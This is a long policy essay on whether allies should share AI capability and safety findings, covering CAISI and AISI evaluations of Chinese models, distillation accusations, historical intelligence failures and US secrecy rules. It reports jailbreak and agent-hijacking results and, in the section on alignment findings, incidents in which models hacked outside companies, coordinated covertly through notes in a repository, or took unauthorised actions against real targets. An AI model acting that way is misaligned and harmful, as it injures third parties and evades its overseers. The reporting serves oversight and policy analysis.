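President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and publish the results. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. When evaluators used a common trick to get around safeguards, that model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

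Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". Allies could ignore the slogan and check the scores, since they could download the same DeepSeek models.

CAISI's second evaluation, in spring 2026, covered DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated how far it lagged behind American models. CAISI assumed that model *i* solves task *j* with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a curve that turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI found the values of θ and δ that best fitted all the results, then looked for the American model closest to DeepSeek's in ability.

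CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own tests, it had matched models only two months old. The results may differ because DeepSeek picked flattering benchmarks or because public test problems got into its training data. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and two of them used non-public problems. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on a public science test to check that it was running the model properly. One of its findings was at odds with Lutnick's slogan: V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 CAISI had found DeepSeek's models more expensive.

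Other testers have produced different figures. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the gap on cyber tasks had narrowed to four to seven months, from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated an average lag of seven months since 2023, a figure that Mahmood (2026) cited to Congress. In July CAISI (2026) assessed another Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, and matched it to American models released four and six months earlier.

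| Who estimated the lag | Chinese models | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Benchmarks it chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro | Five fields, including cyber and mathematics | About 8 months |
| AISI | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
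| Epoch AI, cited by Mahmood | Chinese models since 2023 | General capability | 7 months on average |

Most of these figures are compatible because they cover different models and skills. An official who quotes "the gap" without naming the skill could be wrong by several months. The figures also cover only models that companies have released, so they don't directly measure what either country keeps private.

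CAISI kept publishing research on Chinese models after the White House curbed its other publications in June 2026. NIST lists assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Senator Ted Budd (2026) had asked the White House to let CAISI's research continue, partly because it showed the public how Chinese models compared with American ones.

Intelligence agencies may have been slower than the testers to see the gap closing. After the Five Eyes cyber agencies warned in June that the timeline was "not years, it is months", officials told Axios that the rapid rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped to explain the urgency. Axios reported that both countries had caught up "faster than intelligence agencies anticipated". It did not name the officials or give the agencies' earlier forecasts, so outsiders cannot tell how wrong those forecasts were. The Japanese example is also weak because Sakana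 AI's Fugu Ultra switches between publicly available models, including American ones. Its scores are little evidence of whether Japan, which is in any case an ally, can train a frontier model.

### The accusation of copying

An ally can receive intelligence about a rival as raw reporting, an analytic judgment or a public attribution. Raw reporting is what the source supplied, such as an intercepted message or a company's log. Analysts draw a judgment from it and usually say how confident they are. In a public attribution, a government names a culprit and times the announcement partly for diplomatic reasons. The US Director of National Intelligence's 2026 threat assessment called China "the most capable competitor" in AI, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). An ally would need the underlying reporting to test that judgment.

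On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA publicly accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation, which means training on those models' answers. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies described fake accounts, resellers that stripped out customers' details, and prompts designed to extract a model's hidden reasoning. They said Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. They also criticised DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure for leaving out the cost of data obtained this way.

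The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They were less definite about the Chinese state's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". "Likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent in American intelligence standards and 55 to 75 per cent on the British scale. If the agencies were using the word in that sense, they saw at least a 20 per cent chance that Beijing had not known.

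No ally signed the announcement in NSA (2026), which names only the three American agencies, although the agencies called for information sharing with "allied nations". *China rejects cyberattack allegations by US and allies* (Mo, 2025) reports that the United States and 12 other countries had jointly accused Beijing of sponsoring cyberattacks a year earlier. The missing signatures do not prove that allies doubted the evidence, since all the models at issue were American and Washington may not have asked anyone else to sign. But European companies and public bodies use DeepSeek's models, so their governments had reasons to want proof before endorsing the charge.

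That proof would have to come largely from the developers. In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Fox News. The White House made a similar accusation in an April memo, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department then sent a cable warning about models distilled from American ones, TechRadar reported. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). An ally that treated these as separate confirmations might be counting Anthropic's logs several times. The September advisory added allegations about OpenAI, Google and xAI models,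 and logs from those companies would be separate evidence.

The logs could establish copying but not how much it helped. Just Security noted that the gain from a distillation campaign is hard to measure from outside. Because of the June export order, for example, ordinary customers had less than three weeks with Fable 5 before Moonshot released Kimi K3, so Fable 5 probably contributed only to the last stage of training, if at all. The agencies alleged that Moonshot had drawn on 18 American models in total, and together these could have mattered far more.

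China's Ministry of Commerce said the US accusations had no factual or legal basis (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). It called distillation a common practice, said American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. It also offered talks. The foreign ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance but did not address the allegations against each company, as The Next Web noted in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. Distillation is common, as the commerce ministry said, but that does not answer the charge that the companies used fake accounts to evade restrictions.

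Allies need to know who is right about the importance of copying because their policy depends on it. If Chinese companies depend on answers from American models, blocking their accounts should widen the gap between American and Chinese AI. If their own researchers made most of the progress, blocking accounts will achieve little, and allies that expected it to work will again find China ahead of their forecasts.

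The agencies also suggested that American developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers and tell legitimate researchers that they are doing so. An allied laboratory that tested a model through ordinary accounts could then get false results if the developer mistook it for a copier.

### The source called Curveball

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, allies shared a great deal of intelligence about Iraq's weapons and still misjudged them badly. Rafid Ahmed Alwan, an Iraqi, arrived in Germany in November 1999 and asked for asylum. He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The BND passed his claims to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The Americans knew him by the code name Curveball, and the DIA circulated "almost 100 reports" from him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence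 Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*.

Only one American had met Rafid Ahmed Alwan, the source codenamed Curveball, before the Iraq War, and that official doubted him. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) shows that the Americans could check little of his account because the BND refused to give the CIA direct access to him or the original transcripts. Alwan had spoken in Arabic and English, the Germans had written his answers in German, and the DIA had translated them into English.

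German ministers thought they had dealt with the risk. Joschka Fischer, then foreign minister, later wrote that they had decided to give the Americans everything but warn them that the claims came from a deserter and "could be completely wrong". Kundnani (2011) objected that this account made Germany sound more open than it was, because the BND would not let the Americans question the deserter.

The warning was missing from the speech that Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, gave to the United Nations in February 2003. He described an eyewitness and said other sources had corroborated the account. The BND officer who supervised the case was aghast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, said he had warned his superiors that the source was probably a fabricator. George Tenet, the CIA's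 director, and his deputy John McLaughlin denied hearing any such warning.

The CIA first questioned Alwan in March 2004, a year after the invasion, and he could not explain the contradictions in his story. He admitted in 2011 that he had made it up. Germany had prevented an early check by refusing access to him, but officials in Washington chose to treat his story as fact without one.

If a European service had an informant in a Chinese AI laboratory, allies could test his claims more directly. Suppose he reported that the laboratory had a secret model able to break into hardened networks. The service could ask him to run a few unpublished problems on it and bring back the answers. Correct answers would show that he had access to a capable model, though it might be another company's. Asking would also put him in danger, so the service might refuse, as the BND did.

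### When several allies agree

Suppose analysts start with a 20 per cent probability that the secret model exists, which is odds of 1 to 4. They receive a report that is four times as likely if the model exists as if it does not. Multiplying the odds by four makes them even, or 50 per cent. If three allies send such reports from separate sources, the odds become 1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. If all three allies got the story from the same informant, the second and third reports add nothing and the probability stays at 50 per cent. If two share an informant and the third has another, the probability is 80 per cent.

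Rules that protect sources make it easier for allies to mistake one source for several. A sanitised report leaves out who supplied the information, and originator control may stop one ally from telling another. Canada could then receive the same informant's story from London and Berlin and think that two services had confirmed it. Allies could reduce this danger by giving each source a code number that stays with every version of a report, so recipients could spot repetition without learning the source's identity.

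Britain and the United States had this problem with claims, made before the Iraq war, that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The CIA withdrew its reports of the attempt after learning that they rested on forged documents. Britain stood by a similar claim, saying it had other evidence that it had not shared with Washington. A British review later supported the claim, but American analysts could not easily have judged whether that evidence was independent of the forgeries.

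Sources can also be partly independent. If three teams each estimate China's lag with a typical error of three months, and their errors are unrelated, the average has a typical error of about 1.7 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, because the teams use similar tests or read the same papers, the typical error is about 2.7 months, so the second and third teams improve the estimate very little.

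AISI and CAISI each found that GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in cyber ability on at least some tests. Each used its own set of tasks, so their agreement is decent evidence of what GLM-5.2 can do. But neither could have detected a better model that Z.ai had kept private, so their agreement is no evidence of whether one exists. Their Kimi K3 results, which NIST published as a joint assessment, should count as one piece of evidence, even though both governments are named on them.

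### Whether shared estimates calm a race

People who favour sharing argue that governments race harder when they imagine the worst, and that good estimates from several allies would restrain them. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s supports part of this argument. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence judged that the Soviets could have about 500 intercontinental missiles by 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the danger of falling behind, and in March 1961 he asked Congress for money to double Minuteman missile production capacity.

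Better sources then showed that the estimate was too high. American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in August 1960. From April 1961 British and American officers together questioned Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who told them that the missile programme was far behind what Moscow claimed. Neither ally had to rely on the other's summary of what he said, as the Americans later did with Curveball. By September American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25.

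The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that it would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. This is strong testimony that bad estimates contributed to the arms race, but officials settled on that number years after the estimate had fallen. Rivalry between the armed services and pressure from Congress also kept the number high.

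Opponents of sharing can point out that accurate information may also provoke a rival. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official publicly described how far ahead the United States was in nuclear weapons. A year later Soviet missiles were in Cuba, and many historians think Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, put them there partly to make up for the Soviet disadvantage.

Politicians can use almost any estimate of AI capabilities as a reason to go faster. When CAISI found DeepSeek well behind in 2025, Lutnick promised to keep America in the lead, and when officials thought China was catching up in 2026, they called for urgency. An estimate shared secretly among allies also cannot reassure Beijing, which never sees it. Sharing is therefore likely to calm the race only slightly, mostly by correcting exaggerations before governments commit money. It is more likely to speed up the race when allies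 repeat one alarming source to each other and take the repetition for confirmation.

Allies could still disagree about the size of the gap, and a joint assessment should show ministers any disagreement. By 1960 the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, was predicting far more Soviet missiles than the Army and Navy were. A president who read all the figures could ask why the highest came from the service with the most to gain. If Britain thought China was four months behind and the United States thought eight, an agreed figure of six would keep ministers from seeing the disagreement and asking what caused it.

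## Whether safety findings should be confined to cleared officials

Outsiders can check estimates of China's lag in AI because the testers published their results. In 2026 the US government became much less willing to let outsiders see findings about American models, or even the rules for testing them. Some of its reasons are good, but secrecy keeps findings from many of the people who could fix a problem or spot a mistake.

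### The American turn to secrecy

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the NSA, the Treasury and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and decide what score makes an AI model a covered frontier model. The NSA's director designates such models after consulting other officials. Developers and researchers see the assessments only "as appropriate".

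A developer can refuse to lend the government a model, because the order does not authorise compulsory licensing, but the developer has no say over the designation. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Trump gave no reason in the order for classifying the benchmark. One possible reason is that a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. Another is that some of the test problems might be modelled on government networks.

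A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations while they put the order into effect. The officials were increasingly worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. The story relied on unnamed sources, but ABC News reported that by August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

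The White House finished its voluntary framework by the early-August deadline, then declined to publish it. Trump had ordered officials to classify the benchmark but not the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. An official told Axios that calling things unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which is a weak reason for withholding the framework. Forlini (2026) wrote in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that it was unclear whether the motive was national security or a wish to avoid outside advice.

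Some of the framework's contents leaked. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but companies at a White House briefing heard no clear definition of either phrase. The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

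Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, requested the text of the White House framework for testing AI models under freedom of information law on 7 August and later sued. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the value of the records "is measured in weeks". The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A few days later the government gave Protect Democracy 132 pages of records. Officials had redacted nearly everything of interest, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

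Senator Budd, a Republican, wanted CAISI to keep publishing. He agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical but argued that open findings help outside researchers. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* warned that the administration had a history of using regulation to favour some companies and had already retaliated against AI companies.

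Nolan reported that smaller developers feared customers would come to prefer "government-approved" closed models, although companies outside the framework would also face fewer obstacles while catching up. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy also favours large companies, because they have read the rules and most open-source developers have not.

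CAISI has since resumed publishing, but selectively. Its reports on Chinese models restarted about five weeks after the reported halt, with an assessment of GLM-5.2. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, which is how much an AI model improves what a person can do. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI.) But in early December, NIST's list of the centre's work included no new evaluation devoted to an American model. AP's November report that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" was therefore too sweeping, but it was right about American models, the ones allies most need to know about. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the last evaluation of an American model on the list was a joint test with Britain from the Biden years.

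### The case for restriction

A government that confines safety findings to cleared officials is relying on four premises:

- Details help attackers more than defenders.
- The government can contain the details.
- Cleared officials can act on them.
- Someone inside the cleared group will catch its errors.

The policy makes sense only if all four premises are roughly true. If the details leak anyway, for instance, attackers can learn them while most defenders still don't know them. The premises may also hold for one finding but not another, so a good reason to classify a virus recipe is not a reason to classify everything else a tester discovers.

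### Whether details help attackers more

The case for confining safety findings to cleared officials is most convincing in biology. Suppose testers get a model to write a working recipe for making a virus more contagious. The human immune system can't be patched like software, and a new vaccine takes months at best. Publishing the recipe would do little to help hospitals prepare for an outbreak, and an attacker could follow it.

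The case for keeping a software flaw secret weakens over time. The vendor needs exact details to fix the flaw, but its customers only need to install the fix. Attackers benefit most if they get the details before customers have installed it. This is a good argument for secrecy lasting weeks or months, but not for the ten years that American classification lasts by default.

The US government's publications are hard to reconcile with a strict rule of secrecy. CAISI announced that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits, and that they block fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it was compared with. An attacker could use this to choose which model to download. Officials could answer that Z.ai had already released the weights, so nobody could withdraw the model, whereas an American developer can fix a closed model before the public hears about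 the problem. This justifies waiting for the fix, but not keeping the finding secret afterwards. Publishing only the faults of Chinese products also invites suspicion that the government is protecting American ones.

### Whether governments can contain them

The history of differential cryptanalysis is the best evidence that a small group can keep a technical secret. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks for differences between the encrypted versions that occur more often than chance would produce. The attacker can use these to infer information about the key. IBM researchers knew the method by 1974, when they were designing what became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's cipher for unclassified data. The NSA knew it too, and IBM agreed to keep it secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli cryptographers, rediscovered the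 method and published it around 1990. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed that the DES designers had known about it. He explained that disclosure would have weakened the US advantage over other countries in cryptography.

The secret lasted about 16 years and benefited people without clearances. IBM had designed DES to resist the attack, so breaking the full cipher this way took some 140 trillion chosen messages, far too many to be practical. But designers elsewhere did not know to guard against it. NTT, a Japanese company, published a cipher called FEAL in 1987, and Biham and Shamir's method broke it easily. The secrecy that protected users of an American standard left an ally's product exposed. The case also doesn't show that adversaries were ignorant of the method, because Soviet codebreakers would hardly have announced finding it.

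Few people outside government studied ciphers in the 1970s, which probably did more to protect the secret than any security rule. If each capable team has a 2 per cent chance every month of independently discovering a particular secret, the secret has about an even chance of lasting a year with three teams, but is more likely than not to be discovered within a month with 40. Frontier AI has many capable teams, and the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were following closed ones more closely than they had in 2025. A rival can also learn what is possible by building a comparable model. Axios reported that Z.ai itself announced that it had a model that was unusually good at hacking.

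Governments also lose secrets to thieves. EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in the file-sharing software in Windows. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. It warned the company only after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had obtained some of the agency's hacking tools. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May, attackers whom the American and British governments later linked to North Korea used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the National Health Service trusts in England.

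This shows that even the NSA can lose its most dangerous secrets, and that an ally's hospitals may be harmed as a result. It is weaker evidence for early publication. Microsoft's fix had been available for eight weeks when WannaCry struck, and many victims had not installed it. EternalBlue was also a weapon that the NSA wanted to keep using, whereas officials who withhold a safety finding may have no use for it. And a safety finding that contains only a model's success rate is less useful to a thief than a finished tool.

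Supporters of restriction can accept all this and ask for only a few weeks of secrecy, which governments can often maintain, at least when few people know. But governments usually cannot classify what a company discovers on its own, so the developer's employees may know the same facts without any clearance.

### Whether cleared officials can act

Clearances go to people whose government work requires access to secrets, and most people who repair software or run hospitals do not have them. Trump's order partly addresses this by creating a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, in which agencies and companies find and confirm software flaws and distribute fixes. A bank can install a fix without knowing that a classified test led to it. The order also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

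Issuing a fix without explaining the flaw is a good approach for ordinary software, and IBM quietly strengthened DES in much the same way. However, a fix without an explanation may not seem urgent. Before WannaCry, NHS Digital, which ran the health service's IT, had twice told English trusts to install Microsoft's update, but it could not tell them how long the NSA had been using the flaw. Knowing this might have persuaded some trusts to act faster, though many had old equipment and too few staff, which a briefing would not have fixed.

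Officials can also have reasons not to act. The NSA both breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones, so its hackers may want to keep open a flaw that its defenders want repaired. An NSA director who learns that a model can defeat a widely used firewall faces the same conflict.

The problem is worse for allies. The order does not mention them, although Axios noted that they were waiting to see the rules. A cleared official in London or Canberra can act only on findings that the US government chooses to share. The American clearinghouse may still help allied hospitals, because a manufacturer that fixes its product normally sends the update to customers everywhere. The clearinghouse cannot offer similar help with a fault in a closed model, which only the developer can change.

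### Whether insiders catch their own errors

Publishing a test lets readers judge how far to trust its results. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 explains that the model's overall cyber score comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so its margin of error is wider than for other models. NIST also warns that the simulated network had no active defenders and that the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. A developer whose model failed a classified benchmark could not point out flaws in the test.

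Testers have a sound scientific reason to hide the test problems, which is to keep them out of training data. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that NIST also hides test data in an unclassified programme launched in August. But testers can hide the problems and still publish how they chose them, how they scored the answers and how much the results varied.

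Those who trust cleared officials can point out that the NSA, CAISI and the national laboratories employ many competing scientists who would enjoy finding faults in one another's work. That safeguard failed before the Iraq war, when doubts about the source known as Curveball circulated inside the CIA and Colin Powell still presented Curveball's story as fact. The agencies also answer to the same president. AP reported in November that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics feared that CAISI's findings could be "altered or muted" to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and influence.

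Outsiders could check whether the keys in DES were long enough, but not why its internal tables were designed as they were. Because the government published the cipher, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman could calculate in 1977 that its keys were too short and that a $20 million machine could find one within a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. The weakness may have been deliberate, since the NSA had persuaded IBM to accept the shorter key. The tables made the cipher stronger, but IBM and the NSA kept the reasons for their design secret, and many people suspected for years that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them.

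### Misuse findings and alignment findings

A misuse finding describes how a model could help an attacker, while an alignment finding describes how the model itself deceives its testers or escapes the limits they set. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's controls. It treats actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking as instructed.

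Attackers usually gain less from alignment findings, such as the discovery that a model hid its plans from a tester. Other developers gain more, because they train their models in similar ways and may have the same fault without knowing it. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nolan reports that two OpenAI researchers later explained in a public talk how this began. Agents that were struggling with security tasks had started leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, then shared partial exploits and divided up the work. Any other developer can now search its own repositories for such notes. The October guidance advises companies to restrict communication between agents to intended channels, and engineers are more likely to accept that inconvenience if they know what happened without the restriction.

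Alignment findings are also easier to misread. AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in July, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributed them to a few connected behaviours. Its researchers did not fully understand why the models had turned from the test to real people and organisations. A model might have ignored the limits, misunderstood them, or mistaken the real targets for part of the exercise. Researchers would have to repeat the test with clearer instructions, in different environments and on other models to tell these explanations apart. That could take a long time for a government with only one team of cleared testers.

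Independent researchers also have less to lose from an embarrassing finding. In August Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test that Irregular was running and had set up wrongly. Irregular stressed that the setup was at fault and that the model had not escaped from a sealed environment. That account may well be right, but it comes from the company that made the mistake.

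These are reasons to publish alignment findings by default, with some exceptions. The log of a model's escape may contain a working exploit, which testers should withhold until the flaw is fixed. A published test for deception may enter later models' training data and teach them to recognise it, so testers should keep some versions private. The NSA has accepted part of this argument. One of the ten voluntary practices it recommended with NIST and CISA is "Share Information Publicly", and the guidance also encourages companies to work with independent evaluators.

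### Partial remedies

The easiest remedy is to publish the rules and keep only the individual cases secret. The White House did this in November 2017, six months after WannaCry, when it released the charter of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which officials from several agencies decide whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw the government has found or keep it for intelligence work. The charter let critics see which agencies decide and what they should consider, but it did not settle the argument about how many flaws the NSA keeps. It also allows agreements with foreign or private partners to restrict disclosure, so copying it would not remove a developer's veto. The 2026 framework is already unclassified, so the White House could release it and keep the benchmark secret.

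Delayed publication is better than permanent secrecy for most cyber findings, but not for a recipe for a virus, which would never be safe to publish. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The deadline puts pressure on the manufacturer, and everyone knows when the secrecy will end. A government could set a similar date for each cyber finding and require a senior official to justify any extension in writing. The delay should depend on how quickly people can act. If open-weight models catch up within four months, a 90-day delay would use up much of an ally's warning time, so allied officials would need the finding at the start of the delay.

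Officials could instead publish a conclusion and classify the method, much as they give allies sanitised versions of intelligence. This is enough when the public only needs to take a simple precaution, such as installing updates faster. It works less well when people dispute the conclusion, as the long suspicion of DES showed.

Biologists tried a compromise of this kind in 2011, after teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Scientists and health officials who needed those details, many of them abroad, were supposed to get them separately, but nobody found a workable way to do this. In March 2012 the board reversed itself and backed publishing revised papers. AI testers would face some of the same obstacles, including export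 controls, if they tried to share details with selected foreign researchers.

Governments can also clear outside scientists to examine the evidence. In 1993 the Clinton administration wanted telephones to use Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher, in a chip that would let police with legal authority listen in. Five cryptographers from outside the NSA examined the cipher under secrecy rules and found no significant risk that anyone could break it by a shortcut. They appear to have been right. After the NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, outside researchers soon broke a version only slightly weaker than the real one, but nobody is known to have broken the full cipher by a practical method. The chip did have a flaw outside the cipher. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, tested a prototype and found a way to use the encryption while defeating the police access. The panel's first report had covered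 only the cipher.

An AI panel would need to choose its own questions and run its own tests on the model. It should include scientists from allied countries, who could tell their governments whether an American conclusion was sound without revealing the evidence. Clearances can take months, though, and people who accept them may have to submit their later writing for government review, so some of the best critics would refuse.

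Legislators can demand answers that scientists cannot. In 1978 the US Senate Intelligence Committee used secret material to investigate the rumours about the Data Encryption Standard, and published an unclassified summary. The committee reported that the NSA had persuaded IBM to accept the shorter key and had helped indirectly with the internal tables, but had not tampered with the design. Suspicion continued because readers still had to take the committee's word, but the report established a good deal that the NSA had not volunteered. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, would go further and put frontier AI oversight under a civilian-led federal framework, arguing that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

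Congress has no duty to look after allies, and allied parliaments would find it hard to supervise what their governments receive. Under the third-party rule, a British minister might need Washington's consent before showing an American finding even to a committee whose members can see secret material. Britain and the United States could agree in advance that each country's oversight committee may read what the other country supplies. Without such an agreement, a minister could tell Parliament that a model was safe, or too dangerous to allow into Britain, and no member could ask to see the evidence.

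## Existing agreements and proposals for a standing arrangement

Between May and November 2026, allied governments endorsed at least six public texts about AI. The governments mostly promised to share testing methods or general advice, and only Britain and Canada named a channel for sharing classified information.

### What the 2026 texts promise

Australia and Britain signed a memorandum on 25 May. According to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), they "aim to" share information on new capabilities and risks, exchange good testing practice and do joint research. Australia was still setting up its institute, so Britain would probably have supplied most of the information at first. The overview does not mention classified material or developers' consent.

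The heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued a joint warning on 22 June in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They told business leaders to disconnect systems that did not need to be online, install updates faster, deal with unsupported software and limit access to critical systems, according to The Record's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm about AI’s threat to cybersecurity*. This was advice to companies, not an agreement between the agencies, and because it was public, companies outside the Five Eyes countries could use it too.

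In August the five countries' home affairs and security ministers met in Sydney. According to their communiqué, the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), they "committed" to working with industry, including on "timely access to frontier models", and "shared" lessons from tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined emergency. But they only "discussed" which characteristics of a model might call for more government scrutiny, the subject closest to capability findings. The ministers did not publish a list of those characteristics, define "timely" or name a channel.

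Six days after the meeting, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, reportedly without letting AISI test it first. This did not necessarily breach the commitment, since the ministers may have meant access for defenders after release. The ministers also lacked the authority to promise much more, because neither the NSA nor CAISI answers to them.

Britain and Canada went furthest on sharing classified information. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), published on 13 October, they promised to improve information sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", and to hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, new risks and evaluation methods. They promised only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which would let Canadians see evidence for themselves.

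The two governments did not define "sensitive reporting", which could mean test results or only intelligence about hackers who use AI. Five Eyes channels would give a Canadian tester a secure line and familiar handling rules, but they would not authorize Britain to send information that belongs to an American company.

### The institutes' network and two wider declarations

The international network of government AI testing institutes, founded in November 2024, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.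 The members share knowledge about how to test models, which is useful because institutes cannot compare results if they measure the same thing differently. However, an institute can teach another its method without disclosing any model's test results.

A larger group of leaders issued a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to share reports of serious safety incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists the president of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including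 Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

The United States, Britain and New Zealand were not on the launch list. The American absence matters most, because the institution would have to learn from the developer or the US government that a closed American model had crossed a threshold. The leaders did not propose a duty to report this.

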